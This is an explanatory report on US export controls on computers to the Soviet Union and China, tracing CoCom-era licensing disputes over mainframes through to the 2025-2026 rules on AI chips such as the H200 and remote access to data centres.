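# US Export Controls on Computers to Russia and China, from the Cold War Embargo to AI Chips

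## How US export controls on computers work

Export controls are government restrictions on what companies may send abroad. The United States has applied them to computers since the 1950s, first against the Soviet Union, its allies and communist China, and in recent years mainly against China and Russia. Much of the legal framework has stayed in place even as computers have changed from room-sized mainframes to warehouses of specialised chips. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, trace today's restrictions on AI chips back to a 1949 arrangement between the United States and its allies.

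Compute is the amount of computing power that someone has or uses. An AI chip is a processor built for the large parallel calculations used to train and run AI models, such as the H200 from the American company Nvidia. Developers link thousands of these chips in data centres, so a government that limits access to the chips also limits compute.

### Licences and dual-use goods

An export licence is government permission to send a controlled item to a particular buyer in a particular country. For computers and chips, the exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls on dual-use goods. If the buyer later ships the machine to another country, or hands it to someone else in the same country, that transfer can need a licence too.

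Exporters can apply to sell items that require a licence, and BIS sets a review policy for how officials will treat their applications. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse by default, while under "case-by-case review" they weigh each application on its facts. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) moved the H200 chip from presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China, subject to conditions. Exporters still needed a licence to sell the chip there, but they had a better chance of getting one.

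Dual-use items have both civilian and military uses. The official definition, in BIS's *“Dual use” and other types of items subject to the EAR*, also mentions terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. (The EAR are the Export Administration Regulations, the rules that BIS enforces.) Computers fit the description unusually well because their owners can change what they do by changing the program. Galeev and Sastry found in Soviet archives that a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism operator and the Soviet Olympic Committee could all be trying to get the same IBM computer. An official in Washington could not have determined from the hardware which of those buyers to worry about.

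### Who decides

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the licence, but the Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review any application. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) sets out the timetable. BIS has nine days to refer an application to the other departments, ask for more information or settle the case itself. A reviewing department then has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and must give a legal ground if it recommends denial. If it doesn't respond in that time, it is treated as having no objection.

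When the departments disagree, the chair of an interagency committee decides. A department that objects can appeal to a panel of assistant secretaries, then to a board of the four department heads, and finally to the President. Both the panel and the board decide by majority vote. The departments have 90 days in total, although requests for information can pause this period. The President has no deadline.

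Commerce holds or appoints the chair at every level of license review below the President. Defense, the department most likely to want a license refused, can keep appealing but has no veto. Commerce is also responsible for helping American firms sell abroad. In 1985 the Reagan administration tried to reduce the conflict between these two roles by separating export licensing from the office that promotes exports.

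BIS normally writes the rules it applies. The November 2026 rule on remote access (using a computer in another country over a network instead of importing it) was an exception. The agency's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

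### Item, destination, user and use

An exporter has to establish what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* sets out these questions, and the answer to any one of them can make a licence necessary.

The same computer may need an export licence for one country but not for another, because the requirement depends on both the item and its destination. The exporter first finds the product on the Commerce Control List, which describes controlled goods by their technical characteristics, gives each a classification number and states the reason for controlling it. The exporter then checks a chart that lists countries against reasons for control. If there is an X where the country and the reason meet, the shipment needs a licence unless a published exception applies.

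Controls on users and uses can apply to anything under the regulations, including ordinary goods not on the Commerce Control List. The published exceptions generally do not apply to these controls.

The main control on users is the Entity List, on which BIS names organisations that cannot receive controlled items without a licence. According to BIS's *Entity List*, the list first appeared in February 1997 and named organisations whose activities raised the risk of diversion to programmes for weapons of mass destruction. Diversion means moving an exported item to a user or a use that the licence does not allow. The government has since widened the grounds for listing to include activities against US national security or foreign policy. Each entry states which items it covers, and some cover every item under the regulations. An exporter may therefore need a licence to send a listed institute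 a part that an unlisted firm in the same country can import without one.

The Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and where appropriate the Treasury, decide who goes on the Entity List. Under the regulation reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Procedures for End-User Review Committee Entity List*, they add a name by majority vote but remove one only by unanimous vote, so a single department can keep a company listed.

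Controls on use depend on what the exported item will be used for. The older ones cover uses such as missile and nuclear programmes. The November 2026 rule is also a control on use. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the rule can require a licence for chips bound for a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the centre will supply significant compute to companies headquartered in China.

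An item's specifications and destination are easier to establish than who is buying it and how it will be used. A chip's speed is on its data sheet, and the destination country is on the shipping label. Finding out who is behind the buyer may take an investigation, and even an honest buyer may not know what the machine will be used for in two years.

### CoCom

Blocking a US export achieves little if the buyer can get a comparable product from a source the US does not control, a problem export officials call foreign availability. During the Cold War the main remedy was CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, in which the United States and its allies agreed on what not to sell to communist countries. It began work on 1 January 1950 with seven members and had 17 by the end: the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia.

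CoCom was not based on a treaty. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which gave the fullest early description of it in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), doubted that the members had ever put their understanding in writing. Members had no legal duty to obey the committee's decisions, and each carried them out through its own export laws. US aid helped to hold the group together at first. In 1949 Western Europe received almost $6.3 billion in US aid, compared with about $1.8 billion in total trade with Eastern Europe.

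The members kept three lists, for munitions, for atomic energy and for industrial goods. Computers were on the industrial list, which had three grades of its own:

- goods that members would not sell to communist countries without special permission;
- goods that they could sell up to a fixed quantity;
- goods that they could sell if they kept watch on the end use and reported the sale to CoCom.

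Most of the disputed dual-use goods were in the top grade. Members revised the lists every few years and published no details of their debates. Outsiders could still work out most of what the lists contained, because several governments published nearly identical national lists.

A company needed an exception to sell an embargoed computer. Its government requested one at a weekly meeting in Paris, where every member had to agree, so any member could veto the sale. The United States was the most likely to do so, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls* (2006).

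The United States also used exceptions the most, requesting 500 of the 1,035 that CoCom approved in 1978. The Office of Technology Assessment thought the American lead in computers might explain this, because computers were among the most frequent entries on the embargo list and US firms were often the preferred or only suppliers. The value of approved exceptions for all goods rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, a steep increase even after inflation. By then, the embargo on many products had become a system for deciding which sales to allow.

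For a time, the allies used a separate committee, ChinCom, to control exports to China. They set it up in 1952, during the Korean War, and applied stricter rules to China than to the Soviet Union. The members ended this gap, known as the China differential, in 1957. But American rules stayed tougher on China until the Nixon administration began to treat the two countries alike, according to Marks in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*.

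### The Wassenaar Arrangement

CoCom closed on 31 March 1994, a little over two years after the Soviet Union broke up. Its successor is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a looser body covering conventional weapons and dual-use goods. According to its own history, it had 33 founding members by July 1996, including Russia. China has never been a member.

Members still agree on common lists of goods, but each decides for itself what to sell and to whom, and none can veto another's sale. If one member refuses to export a sensitive item, another may sell essentially the same thing, but it must tell the others, normally within 30 days and at most within 60. In 1999 the United States proposed to forbid such undercutting. According to the Congressional Research Service, delegates from Ukraine and from Russia, a country CoCom had existed to restrain, reportedly blocked the idea.

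American national security controls are still based on the shared list, but Washington alone decides how strictly to treat each country. The United States can therefore refuse a sale to China whenever it likes, though it can no longer veto a Dutch or Japanese sale as it could in CoCom, the Paris-based committee that coordinated Western export controls during the Cold War.

### The three statutes

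The President controls exports under powers delegated by Congress. The Export Control Act of 1949 created the first comprehensive US system of peacetime export controls, intended to protect scarce supplies at home, further foreign policy and guard national security. Wallerstein and Snyder, in *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy*, write that two features of the system survived later revisions almost intact. The executive branch has wide freedom to choose which goods to control, and it can largely make the rules without public comment or court review. More recently, Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the Commerce Department relied on its statutory authority to impose the November 2026 rule without prior notice and comment.

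The 1949 act worked almost as an embargo. Congress softened it in 1969, partly because American firms were losing business to European and Japanese competitors, and softened it further with the Export Administration Act of 1979. The present regulations developed from the 1979 act, which also followed a Pentagon task force's advice to focus less on finished products and more on manufacturing know-how and key production equipment.

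Congress wrote these laws with expiry dates and often let them lapse. From 1994 to 2018, apart from ten months in 2000 and 2001, presidents kept the controls in force by declaring a national emergency and using emergency economic powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 has no expiry date, so the controls no longer depend on those powers. It also required the President to set up a process for finding "emerging and foundational" technologies that need new controls. The AI chip rules are based on this act.

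### Chronology

- 1949: Congress passes the Export Control Act, and the United States and its allies found CoCom.
- 1952: The allies create ChinCom and hold China to stricter rules than the Soviet Union, a difference that lasts until 1957.
- 1969: Congress tells officials to take foreign availability into account when they control a product.
- 1979: Congress passes the Export Administration Act, and the Soviet Union invades Afghanistan, after which CoCom's members agree to propose no more exceptions for Soviet buyers.
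- 1983: The Reagan administration moves China into the same export group as the West European members of NATO, which eases sales of many computers.
- 1994: CoCom closes.
- 1996: Russia and 32 other states complete the founding of the Wassenaar Arrangement.
- 1997: The Commerce Department publishes the first Entity List.
- 2018: Congress passes the Export Control Reform Act.
- 7 October 2022: BIS issues controls on advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and supercomputers, which it revises a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).
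- January 2025: The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips that the Trump administration declines to enforce.
- January 2026: BIS opens the way to case-by-case approval of H200 sales to China.
- June 2026: The Commerce Department extends export controls to AI models themselves, and the developer Anthropic withdraws its two most advanced models worldwide, as Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) recount in *Sovereign by necessity*.
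- 16 November 2026: BIS files the rule on remote access to AI chips, which takes effect three days later.

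## The early proposals to stop computer sales to the Soviet Union and China

Between the 1950s and 1991, the United States proposed many limits on computer sales to communist countries, some much stricter than others. A ban blocks all sales of a class of computer to a country. Under a cap, officials examine each sale of a computer above a set speed but give slower ones little review. A refusal blocks a single sale, and another buyer may still get the same model.

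The United States asked its allies in 1968 to ban computer sales to China. By 1974 it had settled on the same cap for China and the Soviet Union, and for the next few years it argued over individual machines. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, it went back to something close to a ban, but only for the Soviet Union.

### Computers go on the list

CoCom imposed controls on computer sales to communist countries in 1958, according to *Computers for China* (Gong, 2025), a history based on Japanese, American, Chinese and British archives. Before that, electronic computers were already on CoCom's China list during the Korean War, as the CIA's *Comparison of Selected Items in Japanese Export Control List* (1952) shows. They were listed as item 1565, with an exemption for business calculating machines, and CoCom's delegates were still arguing about the item in 1968.

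CoCom could grant exceptions for items on its list. Even so, the Soviet Union faced a nearly total embargo on advanced computers until 1971, when the US government let a British manufacturer supply them to a physics institute at Serpukhov.

The historian Frank Cain has studied how the United States kept Britain, which wanted to sell computers in the East, from losing patience with CoCom. The Wilson Center's *Computers and the Cold War* summarises his research, reporting that Washington let the British export their slower computers but strictly controlled the faster ones. Cain therefore treats the speed limit partly as a diplomatic concession, which reflected how much trade the Americans had to allow to keep an ally in the system as well as how much computing power they thought safe to sell.

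A dispute over Czechoslovakia in 1967 shows how this bargaining worked. Britain and France had each applied to help the Czechs manufacture computer processors, and the United States blocked both deals by objecting in CoCom. The French company, Bull, was majority-owned by the American company General Electric and was in financial trouble. French officials warned that its Belfort plant would probably close without the contract. They also pointed out that only about $2.5 million of the $22 million deal needed CoCom's approval.

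The United States wanted to avoid a dispute. According to the State Department's confidential bulletin *Current Economic Developments*, US agencies had already agreed not to use their own licensing powers to stop the sales. In September they proposed that CoCom members consult each other before selling computer know-how but give up the veto in such cases. France accepted at once, while the other members reserved their position.

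The United States decided in 1967 to allow licences for low-performance computer production lines in Eastern Europe, according to *Minding the Gap* (Cappiello, 2010), a thesis on Western controls and Soviet technology policy in the 1960s. Cappiello attributes the wider opening of computer trade with the region to pressure from Western Europe.

According to the same State Department bulletin, American officials thought that, in return for this flexibility, the talks might make it feasible to control exports to China more tightly than exports to Eastern Europe. They had not worked out how far they would have to relax the East European embargo to get the allies to agree.

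### The attempt to shut China out

CoCom's members met in the autumn of 1968 to revise the computer controls. The American delegation proposed a full ban on exports of listed computers to China, with no exceptions for civilian buyers. It said that, given the state of technology in China, "no computers as defined by the Coordinating Committee should be exported there." It argued that computers could help China build more efficient nuclear warheads and more accurate missiles.

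Japan had already rejected the idea in October, when its foreign ministry told the State Department that tighter controls on computer exports to China were "not acceptable". Japan's trade ministry was encouraging companies to build high-performance computers at home and find customers abroad, and it regarded China as an important trading partner.

In November, Britain's delegate instead asked CoCom to relax controls on computers not intended for space exploration or weapons development. He said that communist countries, like capitalist ones, increasingly needed computers for civilian work such as geological prospecting and censuses. The Americans objected again, arguing that communist countries might use sophisticated machines for nuclear weapons and missiles.

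The British government had money at stake because one of its 1960s programmes covered about half of private companies' research costs for high-performance computers, and those companies needed markets. In January 1969 officials in London offered to accept stricter limits on component technology and production equipment, but Gong quotes them as "not in the mood" to curtail sales of finished computers.

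These talks produced a new China differential in 1969, twelve years after members had abolished the first. It was meant to hinder Chinese nuclear testing. Members halted licensing procedures to China for 42 items, including computers, and simplified procedures for the Soviet Union.

The Americans had won much of what they wanted on China, and Soviet buyers had received easier treatment. This looks much like the exchange US officials had considered in 1967.

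High-performance computers were on CoCom's control list for every communist country, and the differential put even less sophisticated ones off limits for China. In 1972 a Japanese computer firm suggested that Prime Minister Tanaka Kakuei take some computers to Beijing as souvenirs of his visit that September. His government liked the idea but could not get CoCom to approve it.

### One cap for both countries

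By then the United States was changing its policy toward China. President Nixon lifted the total US embargo on trade with the country in April 1971, and in June he published a list of 47 categories of goods that American companies could sell there. High-grade computers were not on the list, but his administration began to consider sales of them case by case instead of banning them outright.

In March 1972 the State Department argued that the differential hurt the United States more than its allies. Because American computers were more advanced, the embargo blocked them and let less capable foreign products through. The Defense Department resisted, but Nixon accepted the State Department's advice to end the differential. In July 1973 he appointed Gus Weiss, an official on his council for international economic policy, to lead a study of how to sell computers to China and what the security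 risks would be.

In March 1974, Nixon raised the cap on computer sales to all communist countries from a processing data rate (PDR), a measure of computer speed, of 8 million bits per second to 32 million, according to the White House's *National Security Decision Memorandum 247* (1974). Companies could sell machines below the new cap under a simplified procedure with set conditions. Officials would review anything faster case by case and approve it only for "demonstrably peaceful applications".

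Nixon kept the restrictions on the technology and factories for making computers. He also ended the separate treatment of China, so that it would face the same American restrictions as the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe.

Equal treatment also brought China a new obligation. A week earlier, in *National Security Decision Memorandum 246* (1974), Nixon had kept the rule that buyers must disclose who would use controlled goods and for what, and extended it to China. Chinese trading companies disliked giving this information and refused on-site inspections, so they had difficulty obtaining any computer above the cap.

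CoCom took longer than Nixon to end the differential. By March 1975 its members had removed 41 of the 42 items, leaving only computers. The differential's purpose probably explains part of the delay, since the United States had singled out computers in 1968 as a tool for designing warheads. The timetable also contributed, because changing the computer item required agreement in CoCom's 1974 review of the computer list, and the United States was still preparing its position for that review when Nixon ended the differential in American policy.

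The new cap fell in the middle of IBM's ordinary product range. Ellsworth (1975), in *Letter to Honorable Rogers C. B. Morton from Robert Ellsworth*, sent the Commerce Secretary a government study of a system that IBM wanted to sell to Intourist, the Soviet state travel agency. It combined an IBM 370/145, with a PDR of 14.8, and a 370/158, with a PDR of 43. A Soviet buyer could therefore get the smaller model fairly easily but needed special approval for the larger one.

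Ellsworth, an assistant secretary of defense, had serious doubts about the sale, partly because he feared it would set an "undeniable precedent" for releasing very large computers to the Soviet Union. A case-by-case system is open to this problem because a company whose sale is refused can point to a similar sale by another company that was approved.

### The Burroughs refusal

In February 1975 the American company Burroughs planned to sell a B-7700 computer to a Chinese state trading corporation, and claimed that the machine was no more capable than computers already sold to the Soviet Union. The State Department objected. In September the Export Administration Review Board, made up of the secretaries of Commerce, State and Defense, rejected the application because it considered the B-7700 too sophisticated for China.

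Besides the B-7700's speed, the Americans were concerned that the Chinese could use it for many kinds of work, from hydraulic engineering to metallurgy. They therefore wanted strict on-site checks, which China would not accept. A year later the United States approved the sale of a Cyber 172, which Gong describes as equally sophisticated, because it would be used only to process seismic data for oil exploration. The United States had thus refused one machine on particular terms, and China remained free to apply for others.

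President Ford also had to consider the Soviet reaction. Congress had recently angered the Soviet government by limiting its access to American credit and tying normal trade terms to freedom of emigration. Ford wanted to save what he could of détente, the easing of tension between the two superpowers, and a conspicuous favour to China would have made that harder.

Deng Xiaoping, then a Chinese vice premier, raised the subject with Ford and Secretary of State Henry Kissinger in Beijing on 4 December 1975. In Gong's account, Kissinger said that American policy did not allow computers capable of ten million operations per second to go to either China or the Soviet Union. In the American record of the meeting, however, someone else gives that figure.

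According to the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1975), Deng mentioned computers "of a speed of 10 million times" as an example of something the Americans might find impossible to supply. Kissinger replied that the United States had refused to sell certain computers to the Soviet Union, but he neither confirmed Deng's figure nor gave another. The official cap was in bits per second, so ten million operations was probably China's estimate of the speed at which the Americans would refuse to sell.

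Kissinger then said he could approve computers "of considerable quality" for China as long as he could maintain the policy towards the Soviet Union. If the Chinese ambassador told him informally what China needed, American officials could look for a model "with technical differences to preserve the principle with the Soviet Union". Washington could then still tell Moscow that it treated the two countries alike.

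Deng promised to consider the suggestion but did not seem to be in a hurry. He said that leaving such issues unresolved would not greatly affect relations.

### The Cyber 76 and the TASS computer

The Defense Department was meanwhile becoming less willing to approve sales to the Soviet Union and its allies. Phenomenal World's *Supercomputer* (2021), a history of the computer maker Control Data, dates the change to November 1975, when Ford reorganised his cabinet and put Donald Rumsfeld in charge of the Pentagon. In a note prepared for a meeting there in March 1976, Control Data's chief executive, William Norris, complained that the department was "inconsistent" in reviewing computer exports and was creating an "adversarial" relationship with industry.

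Control Data had already opened a joint venture in Romania, whose government hoped the relationship would eventually get it a powerful Cyber 80 for oil exploration. The company could not find a department in Washington to support that sale.

Control Data's bigger dispute was over a sale to the Soviet Union, which had spent three years trying to buy a Cyber 76, one of the company's most powerful computers, for $13 million. The stated purpose was weather forecasting as part of a worldwide UN-sponsored system. To reassure the US government, Control Data promised that its own technicians would look after the machine and that the machine's programming would raise an alarm if anyone tried to change its task.

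Defense Department scientists were not reassured. The Pentagon and the National Security Agency used an earlier model, the Cyber 74, to interpret satellite data, break codes and analyse reports on Soviet submarines. Time magazine reported that the Cyber 76 could perform up to 12 million operations per second. The top model in the Soviet Union's main computer series could perform 1.5 million and was not yet in use.

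Stopping the sale became a political cause in 1977. Costick (1977), writing for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, described the Cyber 76 as "one of the largest and most advanced computer systems in the world". He and Congressman Robert Dornan persuaded 309 members of Congress to join them in asking President Carter to stop the sale. On 27 June a House subcommittee held a hearing on computer exports to the Soviet Union.

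Carter at first favoured the deal but changed his mind, and the Commerce Department denied the licence. Time called this "a sound decision". But Cappiello, who cites the record of the June hearing, argues that policymakers of the period sometimes did not know, or refused to believe, how far export controls had already widened the technology gap.

The denial did not establish a ban on American computers for the Soviet Union. The Soviet airline Aeroflot had bought two from Sperry Univac in 1975 for about $5 million each, and the US government had licensed other large systems, including one for the Kama River truck plant. But the Cyber 76 case showed that a peaceful purpose and inspections might not be enough to win approval for a machine so far ahead of anything the Soviet Union could build.

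In July 1978 Carter refused Sperry Univac a licence to sell a computer to TASS, the Soviet state news agency, in protest after Soviet courts sentenced the dissidents Anatoly Shcharansky and Alexander Ginzburg. Officials had worried about what the Cyber 76 could do, but Carter blocked the TASS computer mainly to penalise Moscow for how it treated its critics.

### The tilt to China

In the same month the Carter administration permitted IBM to sell a 370/138 computer to a factory in Shenyang, in north-east China. This time the objection came from an ally, Japan, which told CoCom that it should submit the application itself. Japan argued that the machine's main parts came from outside the United States and that IBM's Japanese subsidiary would assemble it. West Germany, which had had similar incidents with its own IBM subsidiary, supported Japan. The Americans withdrew the request in September,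 Japan submitted it, and CoCom approved it. IBM did not ship the computer until March 1980.

Competition among the allies had been building for years. In 1976 France asked CoCom for five exceptions to sell computers to China, and Britain asked for one. China's leaders had announced plans to modernise agriculture, industry, science and the military, and French officials saw little danger in the sales because they believed the military came last.

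The Chinese government meant to use the commercial pressure on Washington. In April 1978, its foreign trade ministry planned to buy American technology by "fully exploiting the conflict between the US government and US businesspeople".

Early in his presidency, Carter treated China and the Soviet Union equally, but he moved away from this after the United States and China established diplomatic relations in January 1979. That month he told Deng that selling an advanced computer would be no problem if the Commerce Secretary certified it for civilian use only. He also proposed long-term leases to get around the strict controls on sales, and Deng found this acceptable.

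In February the State Department invited allies to discuss sensitive sales to China privately with Washington at a high political level, and to keep special arrangements out of CoCom's meetings. In public, the United States still claimed to be even-handed.

Vice President Walter Mondale told Chinese leaders in August that the United States would ease controls in several areas of advanced technology. In October, the Defense Department issued guidelines that separated Chinese applications from Soviet ones. It would still review each case, but would now consider the sale's likely effect on the military balance. Under that test, it could approve a computer for China and refuse the same model to the Soviet Union.

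Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. In January 1980, Carter suspended licences for high-technology exports to the Soviet Union, including computers, as part of a package of sanctions. CoCom's members also agreed to stop proposing exceptions for Soviet buyers. Until then, a Soviet organisation could apply for an exception to buy a computer above the cap. Without exceptions, the controls came close to banning the sale of every computer that still needed CoCom's approval.

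Policy toward China moved in the opposite direction. In March 1980 the United States proposed a special CoCom procedure that would favour Chinese buyers, and Norway and the Netherlands endorsed it at a meeting on 15 April. The French delegate wanted further discussion and asked the Americans to release three French licences for China they had been holding up. Japan wanted careful checks on how China would use the goods. Denmark, Portugal and the Netherlands insisted that no other country should get the same treatment.

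The members had now reversed the China differential, so the Soviet Union faced the stricter rules. The invasion helped them agree on the change, but discussion of it had begun earlier. Belgium had informally suggested a differential in China's favour by August 1979, and American officials were discussing one that month.

The new policy quickly raised computers' share of the US export licences processed for China, from 22 per cent in 1979 to 41 per cent in 1981. One Chinese research institute acquired two IBM 3032 computers, worth $15 million, that could each perform three million operations per second.

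In May 1982 the United States and Japan agreed to approve sales of the IBM 3033 and the Hitachi M-180 to China. Gong describes both machines as sophisticated enough to help with nuclear development. In 1968 the American delegation had given the danger of aiding China's nuclear development as its reason for selling the country no computers.

Gong argues that the allies gradually weakened the restrictions on China by competing for its market and negotiating with one another in CoCom. The record supports this for the 1970s, when Japan, Britain and France repeatedly pushed for sales that Washington opposed or delayed. But commercial pressure cannot explain why the Soviet Union and China ended up facing such different restrictions. Western companies wanted Soviet customers too, but in 1980 their governments closed much of that market while opening China's further. Sellers kept pressing for looser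 rules, and relations with Moscow and Beijing largely determined which country's buyers benefited.

### A ban on supercomputers

The Reagan administration took office in 1981 "determined to toughen restrictions on the transfer of technology abroad", according to *Export Control Policy* (Hirsch, 1987). It mainly targeted the Soviet Union but continued to ease the rules for China.

During the 1980s the administration pressed CoCom to ban sales of supercomputers, the fastest machines of the day, to the Soviet bloc. The proposed ban was narrower than the American proposal of 1968, which had covered every computer on CoCom's list, but stricter than the 1974 cap. The cap let a Soviet weather service, for example, apply for a very fast computer and offer inspections in return, whereas the ban would allow no exceptions, even for peaceful uses. Only American and Japanese companies built supercomputers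 in any number, so the plan depended mostly on Japan.

A ban on selling the most powerful computers was compatible with looser rules for smaller ones. In July 1984 CoCom's members agreed on new controls that freed many small computers and kept tight restrictions on powerful ones. By 1987, according to Hirsch, the administration seemed to be moderating its policy overall. Supporters of the change wanted to keep the most important technologies from the Soviet Union and drop the restrictions they found unreasonable, and they did not regard this as going soft.

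The political case for strict controls weakened after the Berlin Wall fell in November 1989. The Heritage Foundation accepted that Czechoslovakia, Poland and other new democracies might now deserve Western computers, but wanted the government to lift the restrictions gradually, as the military threat declined. Also in November 1989, Control Data applied for a licence to sell the Soviet Union six mainframes for $32 million, which Soviet engineers would use to analyse the safety of civilian nuclear reactors.

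The Commerce Department granted the licence in August 1990. The company said these were the most powerful computers the West had ever sent to the Soviet Union, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. OKs Mainframe Sale to Soviets* (1990).

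## The reasons for denying computers, and the objections

The case for refusing to sell powerful computers to a rival depends on three premises: the computers would give the rival a military advantage, the rival cannot build or buy equivalents, and the refusal hurts the rival more than the seller. American officials made this case about the Soviet Union, and supporters of the AI chip controls make it about China.

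### Military advantage

During the Cold War, American officials worried that computers would help with particular military jobs, such as designing nuclear warheads, making missiles more accurate and breaking codes.

Computers also helped commanders run battles. *The Cold War Computer Arms Race* (Leese, 2023) traces this use to the Second World War, when the US Navy struggled to coordinate its defences against Japanese kamikaze attacks. The Navy concluded that air defence against jets would be impossible without automation, and built computers to manage the information. The Air Force built SAGE, a system that combined early warning with control of the national air defences.

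These machines suited a wider doctrine, often called the qualitative edge. The United States would offset larger Soviet forces with better weapons rather than match them tank for tank. In *Controls Still Needed on High Technology Exports to the U.S.S.R*, a Heritage Foundation paper published the month Control Data got its licence, McLaughlin (1990) still counted roughly 50,000 Soviet tanks and 4.5 million troops. He thought superior military technology had done perhaps more than anything else to defeat the Soviet Union in the Cold War, and he included supercomputers among his examples of goods that strengthen an adversary's forces.

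Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, apparently agreed that computers were important. In 1983 he told Leslie Gelb, a former American official, that Soviet numbers of troops and weapons "mean little", because modern military power depended on technology and technology depended on computers. Gelb recalled the conversation in 1992, so hindsight may have affected his account.

However, Ogarkov said the Soviet leadership could not make computers widely available in its society, and that catching up would take an economic revolution and perhaps a political one. He did not blame the embargo. His remark is good evidence that computers mattered to military power but weaker evidence for refusing to sell them, since by his account the Soviet Union would probably have lagged even without the embargo.

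Weakness in computing also did not damage every Soviet military system equally. A 1972 US intelligence estimate, which Leese quotes, found that the Soviet missile-warning network had negligible capability but called the air defence network "formidable".

### Whether the rival can find substitutes

The Soviet Union wanted more computers than it could make. In 1970 its state planning committee ordered a 260 per cent increase in production, which Leese says the industry could never have achieved. Soviet engineers were already copying the design of IBM's 360 series for their Ryad machines. Planners turned to Western suppliers, and Soviet intelligence stole technology in case the West stopped selling.

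The Soviet government caused some of the trouble itself. In 1959 Anatoly Kitov, who directed a computing centre at the defence ministry, recommended that the military share its computer systems with civilian economic planners. The military dismissed the idea, removed him from his post and revoked his party membership.

When the United States imposed its controls in October 2022, it assumed that China was in a similar position. According to *United States Announces Export Controls*, a legal commentary, all high-end chips had some connection to the United States, and China made no substitutes of equal quality.

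Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official now at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, argued in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* that China still lacked chips as good as America's. He said that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times more powerful than the best from China's Huawei, and cited an estimate that Huawei would produce only 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026.

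Those figures describe what China can make, but it has access to more. Feith himself cited an estimate that smuggled chips supplied about a third of China's compute by the end of 2025, and noted that Chinese companies also rent chips in foreign data centres. The premise is therefore much stronger for manufacturing than for access.

Opponents also argue that controls drive China to build its own industry. Feith replied that China has come to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls, and that it sought self-reliance before the chip rules. His examples show that China doesn't need an embargo to start building an industry, but not that an embargo has no effect on the pace. They are also a reminder that Chinese industrial policy has often succeeded. His better argument is that chipmaking depends on foreign tools and know-how, which the controls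 also restrict.

### What a refusal costs

In 1990 IBM, Digital Equipment and AT&T were among the American companies pressing for looser controls, according to McLaughlin. They wanted to sell in Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union, where West European and Japanese companies were also looking for customers. In June the House of Representatives voted 312 to 86 for a bill that would have eased exports and reduced the Pentagon's role in reviewing licences.

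Supporters of the bill had a strategic argument as well as a commercial one. A House committee wrote in May that Hungary's banks and hotels lacked up-to-date computers, and that such backwardness would make it harder for East European countries to stay independent of Moscow. McLaughlin answered that these countries needed economic reform and reliable machinery more than sophisticated technology.

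Companies could still sell a lot under the controls. The Commerce Department reviewed about 1,800 applications for exports to the Soviet Union in the year before McLaughlin wrote, and approved 1,251 of them. But those figures leave out any company that expected a refusal and never applied.

The sums are larger now. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in a single quarter before it stopped shipping them in November 2026, according to Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026). Manufacturers cannot keep up with demand for AI chips, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), so for now other customers could probably take up much of the capacity that went into the chips for China. The loss of Chinese sales would be more serious if supply caught up with demand, or if Chinese customers moved permanently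 to a competitor.

Under terms that President Trump announced in December 2025, the US government receives 25 per cent of the proceeds when Nvidia sells H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. If those terms applied to the whole $2.4 billion, the government's share for the quarter would be $600 million.

Besides losing chip sales, the United States might face Chinese retaliation for a strict policy. In 2025 the Commerce Department tried to extend Entity List restrictions automatically to foreign companies at least half-owned by a listed one. The administration shelved the rule after Beijing threatened retaliation, according to Feith.

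### Computer sales as a bargaining chip

With détente, American presidents could also approve a computer sale to improve relations with the Soviet Union or refuse one as a penalty, as Carter did in 1978 when he blocked a sale to TASS, the Soviet news agency. In 1990 the House added a condition to its export bill that Moscow enter negotiations with Lithuania before the United States eased controls on the Soviet Union.

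Using computer sales to put political pressure on Moscow is hard to reconcile with the military argument. If a computer would help Soviet engineers design warheads, talks between Moscow and Lithuania would not make it safer to sell. Refusing to sell a harmless computer could put pressure on Moscow but would not directly improve American security.

The same tension has returned with AI chips. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, discussed China's chip purchases at a summit in October 2025, and the offer of H200s followed in December. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) describes the arrangement as a special licensing agreement that Washington and Beijing had negotiated.

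### Keeping the buyer dependent

Another argument for selling is that a country which buys American computers will neglect developing its own. Leese's account of the Soviet Union in the 1970s gives this some support. Soviet buyers adopted American standards, including software written in English, along with American machines. Because the West seemed willing to supply the computers it lacked, the Soviet Union stopped most of its independent computer development.

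Dependence on Western computer technology left the Soviet Union exposed when Western governments tightened sales after the invasion of Afghanistan. But a seller gains this leverage only by first supplying machines that the buyer can then use. Some of the Soviet dependence also came from copying IBM's designs, and copying didn't require a steady flow of sales.

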